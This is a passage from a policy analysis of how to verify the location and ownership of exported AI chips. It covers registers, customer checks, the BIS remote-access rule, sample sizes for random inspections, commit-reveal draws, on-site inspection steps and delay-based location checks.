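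The Taiwanese case involves newer hardware. EconoTimes reported that the Keelung District Prosecutors Office indicted nine people on August 24, 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. If each server held eight chips, the allegation covers 592 of 1,040 chips. In Taiwan, as in the United States, an indictment is an accusation, not a finding of guilt.

EconoTimes does not describe the servers' route, so it is hard to say which handover first looked wrong. A register would have shown the gap no later than delivery to the declared final site, where all 130 servers should have been accounted for. Even if the other 56 did arrive, 74 would have been missing. Without a list, a visitor might have seen dozens of genuine servers running and not realized that others were missing.

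### What customer checks reveal, and for how long

A customer check should catch a buyer like Janford. In this check, often called "know your customer", a seller or bank asks what the customer does, who owns it and who runs it. An extract from a company registry usually lists the date of incorporation, the directors and an address, and sometimes the shareholders and line of business. An alert seller could notice that a real-estate company wants H100s, that a buyer was founded last month, or that several supposedly separate customers share a director.

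The ultimate owner is harder to identify. A shareholder may be a nominee who holds the shares for someone else, or another company in a country that does not publish who owns its companies. US banks have had a rule for this problem since 2018. A bank must identify everyone who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of a corporate customer, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it (Holland & Knight, *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions*, 2026).

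Both tests have gaps. Five allies who each own 20 percent of a company stay below the ownership threshold, although together they own all of it. The control test depends heavily on what the company says about itself. Singapore found that Huang played down her role to the police, and an executive who does that could do the same to a chip seller.

Even a perfect check describes the customer only on the day it is done. In November 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury agency that wrote the bank rule, proposed to specify when banks must check again. According to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026), a bank would verify owners when a company first opens an account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier answer, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for an update.

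A bank has a fair chance of learning about changes at a customer because it sees the customer's payments, but a chip seller may never hear from the buyer again after delivery. If the buyer takes on new shareholders or rents half its capacity to a new tenant, nothing prompts the seller to repeat the customer check. This is the main reason a check before export cannot replace an up-to-date register. The events in the table could prompt a new check of owners and parent companies after each resale or takeover, and perhaps once a year for large sites.

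### The BIS rule of November 2026

The BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 partly achieves this by making diversion and remote use harder. It requires a license for chips going to certain countries, and it also has a worldwide license requirement that depends on who uses the data center.

The country requirement closes a simple smuggling route. In a Los Angeles case that EconoTimes describes, shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore left the United States with papers that looked valid, because exports to those countries needed no license at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a license for both, as it does for the other three countries on its list, and decides applications case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS considers how effective the country's own export controls are and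 how well its government cooperates with the agency.

The exemption for buyers with a US headquarters or parent depends on monthly reports to BIS. The supplier must file them, according to Morrison Foerster, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The reports are due on the first business day of the following month and must give the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. National Law Review's list of the required contents does not include serial numbers. BIS could therefore learn that a company in Johor had received 800 H100s, but not whether the 800 it has a year later are the same ones.

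The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has separate terms. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a license requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. A&O Shearman reports that when a license is still necessary, BIS will presume that it should approve the application.

The worldwide requirement deals with remote users. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another covered country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

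1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

It therefore takes 758 H100s to cross the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same figure and equates it to 95 eight-chip servers. With B300s, it takes 223 chips.

The limit applies only to the computing power that the covered companies can use, so a data center operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 757 of them to Chinese companies without crossing it. At full efficiency, which Shavit also assumed, those 757 chips could do all the computation used to train PaLM in about 40 days.

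The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centers, which share work as a single pool, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work between them. But a tenant could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of two unconnected operators without either needing a license for the rental. The requirement doesn't cover data centers inside the United States because their chips have not been exported, according to National Law Review.

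The rule requires an exporter to obtain information about the data center's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in the covered countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. There is no 25 percent threshold for ownership. If the data center refuses or is unable to answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a data center customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company, so an exporter may have to ask who the data center's customers are training models for.

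After delivery, the duty passes mainly to the operator, because BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, even if the chips have not moved. National Law Review reports that the exporter must warn the buyer of this at the time of an unlicensed sale. Data centers that already provided such access must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, if they want to continue.

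This still falls short of monitoring. The exporter's knowledge matters at the time of each shipment, so a growing data center will face new questions with every order, but one that has already bought all the chips it needs may face none. From then on, BIS relies on the operator to notice that a tenant has a Chinese parent and to apply for a license, even though it could lose the customer by doing so. An operator in Johor could also go over the limit without signing a new contract if a Chinese company buys its largest customer.

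The legal basis for the remote-use requirement is uncertain too. BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which Congress has not passed. The firm doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. If a court agreed, it might strike down the checks on remote users but uphold the country licenses.

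A201, a data center due to open in Malaysia in 2027, may soon test the requirement. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, citing the New York Times, says the center will have hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers and that its operator expects to use it to supply a Chinese technology company. At CNAS's price of $40,000 a chip, even $200 million would buy 5,000 chips, far above the limit.

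Lenders may watch such sites for longer than chip sellers do, since they have money at stake until the borrower repays. The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии*, a Russian-language account of Bloomberg's reporting, describes how Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's largest banks have asked data-center clients to say who uses their chips and to prove that they comply with the new rule. Lenders also froze work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The clients' answers go to the banks, so they would improve a register only if BIS required operators to report the same facts to the agency.

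## Deciding how many chips to inspect and which ones

A verifier with a million chips on its register can inspect only a small fraction of them. To work out how many to inspect, it first has to decide how large a violation the inspections must detect, how soon, and with how much confidence.

Nuclear inspectors faced the same decisions. Their task is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time, but the standard agreement defined neither the quantity nor the time. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an expert advisory group spent several years working out how to quantify both, along with the risk of detection and the chance of a false alarm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, because it cannot rule out that a state could build a bomb from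 that much. How soon it must detect a diversion depends on how long the state would need to make bomb parts from the material. A state would need seven to ten days with plutonium metal and three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium.

No government appears to have set such a quantity for AI chips. One candidate is the BIS limit on remote use, which equals 758 H100s. As for timing, smugglers can probably get a chip across a border within days, so inspectors will rarely recover it. But if the verifier learns of the loss within a few months, it can still stop the same buyer's next order.

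### From a missing share to a number of inspections

Suppose a register lists N chips, d of them are missing, and an inspector draws one entry at random. She picks a missing chip with probability d/N and a chip that is present with probability 1 − d/N. If she makes n separate draws, the chance that all of them land on chips that are present is (1 − d/N)ⁿ. Her chance of drawing at least one missing chip is therefore

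P = 1 − (1 − d/N)ⁿ

and the number of draws for a chosen P is

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − d/N)

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, inspectors need 299 random draws to have a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one missing chip (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07, rounded up).

This formula allows the inspector to draw the same chip twice, which would waste an inspection. If she sets each drawn chip aside, her odds improve a little each time she finds a chip present, because the list gets shorter while the number of missing chips stays the same. The chance that she finds none of them is then

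(N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, use for nuclear material. For planning, the IAEA has a shortcut. Any one missing chip stays outside a sample of n with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all d of them stay outside, which the agency calls β, is roughly (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Solving for n gives

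n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact calculation never saves more than three inspections compared with this shortcut in the cases that matter for nuclear safeguards. The same is true of the examples below, which all aim for a 95 percent chance.

| Chips listed | Chips missing | Missing share | Draws with repeats | IAEA shortcut | Exact |
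|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 299 | 259 | 258 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 299 | 300 | 298 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 299 | 300 | 299 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,952 | 2,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,992 | 2,990 |

When 1 percent of chips are missing, making the register ten times longer adds only one inspection to the exact figure, because each draw still has a one in a hundred chance of hitting a missing chip. The size of the stock matters only when the sample is a large part of it, as in the first row, where drawing without repeats saves 41 inspections.

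However, a verifier may care about a fixed number of chips rather than a share of the total. Detecting that 1,000 chips are missing takes 298 inspections if the register lists 100,000 chips and 2,990 if it lists a million. As the world's stock grows, a sample of constant size will detect only increasingly large thefts.

More powerful chips require more inspections, because it takes fewer of them to do the same harm. The IAEA accounts for this by dividing the goal amount by the amount in each item, which gives the smallest number of items a state would have to divert. With the BIS limit as the goal amount, that number is 758 for H100s and 223 for B300s. On a list of 100,000 chips, a 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of that size takes 393 inspections for H100s and 1,333 for B300s.

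Single smuggled shipments are too small for random sampling to find practically. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. At $40,000 a chip, the average shipment held fewer than seven chips, less than one full server. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of seven chips from a register of 100,000, a verifier would have to inspect about 34,800 of them. All 50 shipments together come to about 335 chips, though C4ADS thinks its count almost certainly understates the true volume. For the same chance of detecting the loss of 335 chips from a register of a million, a verifier would have to inspect about 8,900.

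A verifier can also accept a lower chance of detecting missing chips. The IAEA's usual detection probabilities are 20, 50 and 90 percent. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, reaching these levels takes 23, 69 and 229 inspections, while reaching 99 percent would take 458. An owner who expects to lose their whole business if caught may not risk even a 20 percent chance of detection, so the right level depends partly on the penalty.

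### Inspections that miss a bad chip, and alarms about good ones

So far the inspector has recognized every missing chip that she drew. In practice the owner may show her a counterfeit, or a different chip with a copied number. Let q be the chance that an inspection recognizes a bad chip, which depends on how hard the chip's identity is to fake. Each draw then succeeds with probability q × d/N, and the formula becomes

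P = 1 − (1 − qd/N)ⁿ

At q = 0.5, the example with 1,000 missing chips out of 100,000 takes about 598 inspections, twice as many as before. At q = 0.1 it takes about 2,994. At q = 0 the formula gives P = 0 for every n, so even inspecting the whole register would find nothing. Spending money on better inspections can therefore raise P as much as spending it on more inspections.

q is a harder problem for nuclear inspectors than it would be for chip inspectors. A state can take a little material from each of many containers, and the loss may be too small to distinguish from measurement error. Bevill and colleagues calculate the detection probability for many such strategies and report the lowest. A state can't take 2 percent of a chip. The closest equivalent is taking one of a server's eight chips, and software can count the chips while the server is running.

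False alarms are a bigger problem for a chip register. If unreported repairs have left 0.2 percent of entries wrong, a round of 298 inspections has a 45 percent chance of finding at least one wrong entry even when nobody has stolen anything. The IAEA generally keeps its false-alarm probability to around 1 percent. A round of 298 inspections would meet that standard only if no more than about one entry in 30,000 were wrong.

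One missing chip should therefore lead to questions and further sampling before anyone accuses the owner. IAEA inspectors calculate a follow-up sampling plan after they find a first defect, and a chip verifier could likewise draw a second, larger sample from that owner only. If a clerical error explains the first missing chip, the second sample will probably turn up no others. If the owner has sold a tenth of his chips, a sample of 29 would include at least one missing chip with 95 percent probability.

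### Drawing chips, servers or sites

Chips are installed in servers, in data centers that may be thousands of kilometers apart, but the formulas treat each chip as a separate item. A register of 100,000 chips, for example, could cover 12,500 eight-chip servers spread evenly over 50 sites.

If the verifier draws individual chips, 298 draws will include chips from nearly all of the 50 sites, about six from each. This gives the best possible statistics, but inspectors have to travel to almost every site. Shavit suggests visiting a site when it holds several of the chosen chips, and otherwise having the owner send the chip to a neutral inspection site, which may also suit owners who don't want inspectors in their buildings.

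Drawing servers takes little more work than drawing chips, because an inspector who has reached a server can read all eight chips' identities at once. How much this helps depends on how the chips disappeared. If someone removed whole servers, 125 of the 12,500 are gone and the verifier needs 295 draws, almost as many as before. If someone took one chip from each of 1,000 servers, 8 percent of the servers are incomplete and 36 draws are enough. Smugglers seem to prefer whole servers, so a careful verifier should plan for about 300 draws and not rely on the other seven chips in each server to reduce that number.

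Picking sites at random saves the most travel, but the chance of detecting losses then depends on how they are spread across sites. If every site has lost 20 chips, a full count at any one site will reveal that chips are missing. If one site has lost 1,000, the verifier must count the chips at 48 of the 50 sites to have a 95 percent chance of including it.

A compromise is to draw sites first and then a fixed number of chips at each, much as the IAEA's two-stage plans sample fuel assemblies held in baskets. The sites should not all have an equal chance. If they did, a room with 16 chips would get as many visits as a hall with 20,000, and a chip in the small room would be far more likely to face inspection. The remedy is to make the chance of a visit proportional to the number of chips. Suppose the verifier makes k visits and draws m chips at each, and a site holds S of the N chips. The expected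 number of times that any one of its chips comes up is

k × (S/N) × (m/S) = km/N

S cancels out, so a chip at a large site has the same chance of being selected as a chip at a small one. In practice, the verifier can number all the chips, draw k numbers, and visit the sites where those chips are.

Giving every chip an equal chance of inspection still doesn't protect against a loss concentrated at one site. Suppose inspectors make 30 visits and check ten chips each time, for a total of 300 inspections. If 1,000 missing chips come evenly from all 50 sites, the chance of detecting at least one is about 95 percent. If they all come from one site with 2,000 chips, each visit has only a 2 percent chance of going there, and the overall chance of detection falls to about 45 percent. A verifier that considered only the number of inspections would wrongly report 95 percent.

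### What 70 inspections a month would achieve

The most specific proposal for site visits is in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a working paper Grunewald wrote with Onni Aarne of IAPS. They propose that importers hire private auditors accredited by BIS. They estimate that if auditors visit sites with more chips more often, about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95 percent probability of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months.

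That is 420 inspections in six months. If each inspection covered one chip, any given chip out of a million would have a 0.042 percent chance of being inspected. So an inspection here must mean a visit to a whole site, and the estimate seems to depend on each visit revealing any diversion there.

It also depends on how many sites there are. If visits are random and a site can expect three in the period, the chance that it gets none is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. So 420 visits would give each of 140 sites, with about 7,100 chips each, a 95 percent chance of being visited at least once. If auditors never returned to a site until they had visited all the others, 420 visits could cover 95 percent of 442 sites. But after a visit, an owner would then know that auditors wouldn't be back for months.

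Aarne and Grunewald describe a visit in which the auditor checks that the number of servers matches expectations and picks a few at random for closer inspection. The count will reveal missing servers. But if the owner of a site with 1,000 servers has replaced ten with empty cases, the count will still match, and an auditor who opens ten servers will have about a 10 percent chance of finding a fake. She would have to open 258 to have a 95 percent chance, according to the first row of the table above. If every visit had only a 10 percent chance of revealing the diversion, the six-month figure for the 140 sites would drop from 95 to about 26 percent. Aarne and Grunewald's cost estimate works out to roughly $3,000 a visit, which probably doesn't cover enough time to inspect hundreds of servers.

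The 95 percent figure is also an average over all chips, so it hides large differences between sites. If auditors make 420 visits in proportion to size among a million chips, the chances of at least one visit in six months are:

| Chips at the site | Expected visits | Chance of at least one visit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.042 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 4.2 | 98% |

If most chips are in very large data centers, the average can be high while small sites get almost no inspections. One of the two smuggling routes that Grunewald and Aird examined in 2023 uses many shell companies that each place small orders, and these companies would be in the first row. A verifier that uses the rate of 70 a month should add a minimum number of visits to small sites, or ask their owners to send in individual chips.

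Even with these gaps, the proposal would be a large change. It would require 840 visits a year per million chips. BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls, and the authors guess that very few of those are routine checks on AI chips.

### Sampling by risk

An inspection is more likely to find a diverted chip at a new reseller in a transit country than at an established cloud provider in Virginia. So it makes sense to divide the register into groups, called strata, and inspect a larger share of the chips in the riskier ones.

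The grouping should rely as far as possible on facts the owner doesn't supply. *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on auditing export compliance, points out that end-use certificates and letters of assurance are essentially the buyer's statements about himself, and that someone who plans to divert goods will not admit it. Better criteria include the country, the age of the company, the type of chip and the results of remote checks. Avellar suggests using delay-based location checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. An anomaly in these checks could move a chip into a riskier group before the next draw.

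Concentrating on risky chips leaves fewer inspections for the rest. Suppose 100,000 of a million chips are in a high-risk group, the verifier has 300 inspections, and 1,000 chips are missing, all from the same group.

| Inspections in the high-risk group | Inspections elsewhere | Detection if the loss is in the high-risk group | Detection if the loss is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 270 | 26% | 26% |
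| 150 | 150 | 78% | 15% |
| 270 | 30 | 93% | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 95% | 0% |

If nothing is known about risk, the plan in the first row is the safest choice. If past cases suggest that nine thefts in ten happen in the high-risk group, the third plan would find the most thefts of any plan that inspects both groups. The fourth would find slightly more until smugglers noticed that inspectors never visited the low-risk group and began buying through companies in it. Inspectors must therefore choose some chips at random from the entire register, including those that look least suspicious.

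Smugglers can also spread a theft over several strata so that it looks small in each. For an invented but realistic uranium enrichment plant, Bevill and colleagues calculated that the diversion hardest to detect took about 20 percent of its material from the depleted uranium and 80 percent from the enriched uranium. Inspectors had only an 11 percent chance of catching it. Shavit raises a similar problem for chips. If several companies each contribute a few chips to a forbidden project, an audit of one company finds little. He proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from their combined stock, although this takes many more inspections.

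Random draws also guard against mistakes by the people who assess the risk. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined how BIS chose end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know or did not use the agency's own targeting guidelines. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, another went back up to five years, and none had done a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and did not record why they picked a shipment. The audit did not cover AI chips, and BIS has since accepted four of its six recommendations, but a chip program run by the same agency could easily start with the same problems.

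Of the 676 checks in that audit, 38 (5.6 percent) ended with an unfavorable rating. This is a poor estimate of the rate for all such exports, because the specialists had picked shipments they thought risky. By contrast, if inspectors check 300 chips drawn at random from the whole register and find every one in place, and the inspections are reliable, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the registered chips are missing.

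Another 94 of the 676 checks ended as "unverified", for instance because the inspectors couldn't find the company or weren't let in. In a random audit, the verifier must not replace a chip it can't inspect with one that is easier to reach, because an owner could then avoid detection by making chips hard to reach. The chip should stay in the sample and count as missing until the owner produces it.

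### A draw that neither side can steer or predict

Owners must not be able to predict which chips will be inspected. A fixed interval, such as every fifth chip on the list, is a poor choice because anyone who learns of one selected chip can work out the rest. The verifier must not be able to choose chips freely either, because a regulator could use supposedly random inspections to harass a company it disliked, and a rival government could use them to get into a particular building.

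A standard cryptographic method, commitment, solves both problems. It uses the hash functions that also keep register entries confidential.

1. The verifier freezes the register and the risk groups, numbers the chips and publishes a hash of the whole list.
2. The verifier chooses a long secret random number, *a*, and publishes its hash.
3. The owner then chooses a random number, *b*, and announces it openly.
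4. The verifier hashes *a*, *b* and the round number together. From the result, a public formula produces the numbers of the chips to inspect.
5. After the inspections, the verifier reveals *a*. The owner checks it against the hash from step 2 and repeats the calculation to confirm that the sample was the right one.

Neither side can control which chips are selected, because the verifier fixed *a* before it knew *b* and the owner chose *b* without knowing *a*. Not knowing *a* also prevents the owner from predicting the selection. With thousands of owners, a public lottery drawn after step 2 could supply *b*. Two rival governments could each act as verifier for the other's chips.

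The method fails if either side can back out when it dislikes the result. A verifier that never reveals *a* may have chosen which chips to inspect, so the rules should void that round's findings. The rules should treat an owner's refusal to give *b* like a refusal to show a chip. Freezing the list first also matters, because otherwise an owner could report a chip as scrapped after learning it was in the sample, or a verifier could move a company into the high-risk group just before the draw.

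The IAEA has a comparable arrangement at plants that make nuclear fuel. The operator declares its operations in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. Because the declarations are already filed, the operator cannot adjust the figures after learning of a visit. The IAEA also inspects several plants at the same time, because a state could otherwise move material between them and have it counted twice. Data centers under one owner would need the same precaution if inspectors only count servers. If inspectors ask to see specific chips by identification number, borrowed chips would not help the owner unless he could also fake their numbers.

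### How repeated rounds add up

A verifier need not do all its inspections at once. If each round has a detection probability P and the chips stay missing, the probability after k rounds is

1 − (1 − P)ᵏ

CNAS proposed inspecting a random sample of chips every two weeks. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, a sample of 23 has only about a 20 percent chance of including a missing one. After 13 samples, or six months, inspectors have checked 299 chips and the chance is 95 percent, the same as if they had checked 299 chips in a single round at the end of the six months. But sampling every two weeks can reveal the loss sooner, with a 50 percent chance of detecting it within about six weeks.

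Small, frequent rounds also avoid long gaps between inspections. If audits happened once a year on a known date, an owner could sell chips the next morning and have almost a year to buy replacements. For the same reason, chips that inspectors have already seen must go back into the next draw, because chips exempt for a year would be the safest to sell.

Many owners would sell gradually. Suppose an owner with 100,000 chips sells 100 every month, and the verifier inspects 50 at the end of each month. After five months, 500 chips are gone and the chance that the verifier has noticed is about 53 percent. After ten months, 1,000 are gone and the chance is about 94 percent. To have a similar chance of catching the owner by the time 500 chips are gone, the verifier would have to inspect about four times as many each month.

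All these figures assume that each inspection is an independent chance to recognize a bad chip. The IAEA distinguishes random measurement errors, which even out over many measurements, from systematic ones, which don't. The same distinction applies to q. If q is 0.5 because inspectors miss half the fakes at random, further rounds will find the others. But if q is 0.5 because there is an even chance that the owner has a fake that passes every time, the detection probability cannot exceed 50 percent, no matter how many chips the verifier draws.

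## Checking that a chosen chip is real, present and held by its registered owner

Once the draw has picked a chip, an inspector has to compare it with its entry in the register. The chance that the inspector will recognize a bad chip, called q in the sample-size formulas, depends on how she makes the comparison. It is close to zero if she only counts boxes and the owner has filled them with good replicas, but probably close to one if she makes the chip sign a fresh random number while its server is cut off from the network.

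### An on-site inspection from notice to record

The chip in the invented register entry, number 48-0071-9926, belongs to Example Cloud and sits in server S-88105 at Example Hosting's building in Johor.

The inspector has to give some notice, because data centers are locked and the operator must arrange an escort. A day is probably enough. She should name the building but not the chips. An owner who learned early which chips she will check could bring them back from somewhere else or label fakes with their numbers.

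At the entrance, the inspector checks the identity papers of the people who meet her and records who employs them, which catches anyone falsely claiming to represent the company. She also chooses which halls to enter. If the owner says a hall is closed for repairs, the chips in it count as missing until he produces them, so he gains little by stalling.

She then finds the server from the operator's floor plan rather than letting a guide lead her to a unit with the right label. On the way she can judge whether the building is plausible for the number of chips listed there. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips in 1,000 eight-chip servers need 5.6 megawatts at full load, and a site with a one-megawatt supply cannot be running them. This comparison catches invented data centers and sites far too small for their declared stock, but not replicas in a warehouse, since nobody expects boxed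 servers to use electricity.

At the server, the inspector reads the numbers printed on the case and the board, then the number burned into the chip. The server must be on for her to read the chip's number, and she should use software she brought, because the owner could make his own software display any number. A mismatch means that someone has moved a label or replaced a chip. Reading the powered chip also catches empty cases and non-working replicas, which have no number to read. In a warehouse, she has to unpack the server and connect it to a strong enough power supply, so she needs to arrange a test bench before the visit.

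A counterfeit could still return a copied number, so the inspector also asks the chip to sign a challenge. But the server could forward the challenge to the real chip in another country and return a valid signature. Before sending the challenge, she should therefore have a technician unplug the server's network cables and connect the server only to her laptop.

Someone who had extracted the key from a real chip could still pass this test by putting the key in a small, cheap computer inside the case. A speed test would expose the substitute. At its peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, an H100 does about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations in a minute. A hidden computer that manages 20 trillion a second would need more than an hour and a half to do the same work. Real chips don't reach their peak rate, so the inspector must allow some extra time, but far less than a hundred times as much.

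These tests interrupt the owner's work. An owner who writes off each $40,000 chip over five years loses about $7 when an eight-chip server sits idle for an hour. The loss rises to about $9,000 if the server is part of a 10,000-chip training run that halts whenever one server drops out. The operator therefore needs a few minutes to remove the server from the job before the test, and the inspector should watch the server during that time.

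She also looks for signs of tampering, such as broken seals, fresh solder around the chip or a board number that differs from the one in the register. These can reveal that someone has moved a registered chip into another server for the visit or tried to extract a key. A thief who works out a key from the chip's power use may leave no mark that she can see, so the verifier might send a few chips from each round to a laboratory.

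Even if the chip is real and present, Example Cloud could have sold it without moving it from the rack. The inspector can ask for the purchase invoice and the insurance policy, but Example Cloud could forge both. Asking Example Hosting separately who pays for the rack is a better check, because both companies would have to lie to hide the sale.

Finally, she records the random number, the signed answer, the time, the people present and her own photographs, and sends everything to her headquarters before leaving. Anyone with the public key can check the signature later, so an inspector who never went near the chip would have trouble inventing a result. A corrupt inspector could still forward the challenge to a chip abroad. If headquarters issues the random number and times the answer, the delay limits how far away that chip can be. She should also put a numbered seal on each unit she tests,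 so that inspectors can recognize a replica or borrowed server if it is presented under another number at the next visit.

### Sending the chip, filming it or timing it

Besides visits, Avellar considers video walkthroughs and delay-based checks, and Shavit would let owners send chosen chips to a neutral inspection site instead.

| Method | Approximate cost | Intrusiveness | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
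| Site visit | $3,000 a visit | High: outsiders enter the machine room | Staging, if the inspector only counts |
| Transport to a neutral site | $2,500 in lost use for two weeks, plus freight | Low for the building, high for the server | The owner can fetch the chip from elsewhere |
| Auditor-directed video | A few hours of staff time on each side | Moderate: a camera enters the machine room | Staged or synthetic pictures |
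| Delay-based location check | $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year | Low: only a short exchange of messages | No answer from chips that are off, and no evidence of ownership |

The first figure comes from Aarne and Grunewald's auditing proposal. The second is the price of eight $40,000 chips spread over five years. The third is a rough guess. The fourth is the yearly cost of trusted servers divided by a million chips. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 such servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total.

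The 840 site visits a year that Aarne and Grunewald propose for a million chips would also cost about $2.5 million, at $3,000 each. The two methods are close in cost, at least at the low end, but a visit covers one site on one day, while the trusted servers could test every running chip daily.

Taking a chip to a laboratory gives inspectors the best conditions for examining it, because the laboratory has the right power supply and tools, but it is much weaker evidence of where the chip has been. An owner who still controls a chip in Shenzhen could fly it to a laboratory in Singapore within a few days and then take it back. The verifier could mostly solve this problem by demanding a timed, signed answer from the registered site as soon as the chip is drawn, before the owner packs it.

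In a video inspection, the auditor tells someone on site where to point the camera. This is cheaper than a visit, but Avellar warns that it is easier to stage or manipulate, including with AI-generated video. The auditor can make this harder by choosing units during the call and asking for unplanned actions, such as pulling a server's power cable while its chips are answering signed challenges. The answers should then stop at once, but an accomplice forwarding them from another country could watch the video and cut them off at the right moment.

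Avellar argues that a check only has to make evasion more expensive, not impossible. That seems right for export control, where smugglers work for profit. It is less reassuring for a treaty, because a government might pay a great deal to hide a forbidden training run.

### What a fast answer proves

A delay-based location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known location, which Transformer calls a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed answer. The signal has to go both ways, so if the answer takes *t*, the distance *D* to the chip can be at most

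D = c × t ÷ 2

where *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. For an answer within 10 milliseconds:

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from the chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Sanya or Shenzhen. Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so the fastest possible answer from there would take nearly 13 milliseconds. Shenzhen is farther away, at about 2,500 kilometers.

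Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives tighter limits:

| Time to answer | Farthest distance in a vacuum | Farthest distance through fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 50 ms | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |
| 134 ms | Anywhere on Earth | 13,400 km |

A careful verifier should use the vacuum column, because a smuggler could build a radio link, and radio signals travel through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum. An honest owner can usually meet the limit with ordinary fiber. For example, Johor is about 300 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur. If the cable between them is 450 kilometers long, the round trip takes 4.5 milliseconds, which leaves 5.5 milliseconds for network equipment and the chip.

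The chip also takes time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometers to the limit, and the verifier can't subtract an average signing time, because a faster chip could then appear closer than it is. Cryptographers have a way to keep the signature out of the timed step:

1. The chip chooses a secret random number, *a*, and sends the landmark its hash.
2. The landmark sends a random number, *r*, and starts its clock.
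3. The chip immediately sends back a simple combination of *a* and *r*, and the landmark stops its clock.
4. The chip signs *a* and *r*. The landmark checks the signature, the hash and the combination.

A computer in Kuala Lumpur cannot answer step 3 for a chip in Shenzhen, because it doesn't have *a*. The protocol depends on the chip keeping *a* inside until that step, since an owner who could read it earlier could give it to a closer computer.

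Delay checks work much better in some countries than in others. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out China, and few ordinary networks would be that fast. C4ADS traced smuggled chips through Vietnam, among other countries, so the checks would be weak on a route that smugglers have used.

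Delay measurements from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur also cannot show which building in the city a chip is in, because the difference in delay between buildings is far smaller than the variation in an ordinary network. If an owner sold his chips to the company next door, the chips would still pass the location check.

#### Slow networks, stolen keys and silent chips

A chip's owner can delay its answer but can't make the answer travel faster than light. A fast answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer is only weak evidence of where the chip is, since it may be in China or in Johor behind a congested connection.

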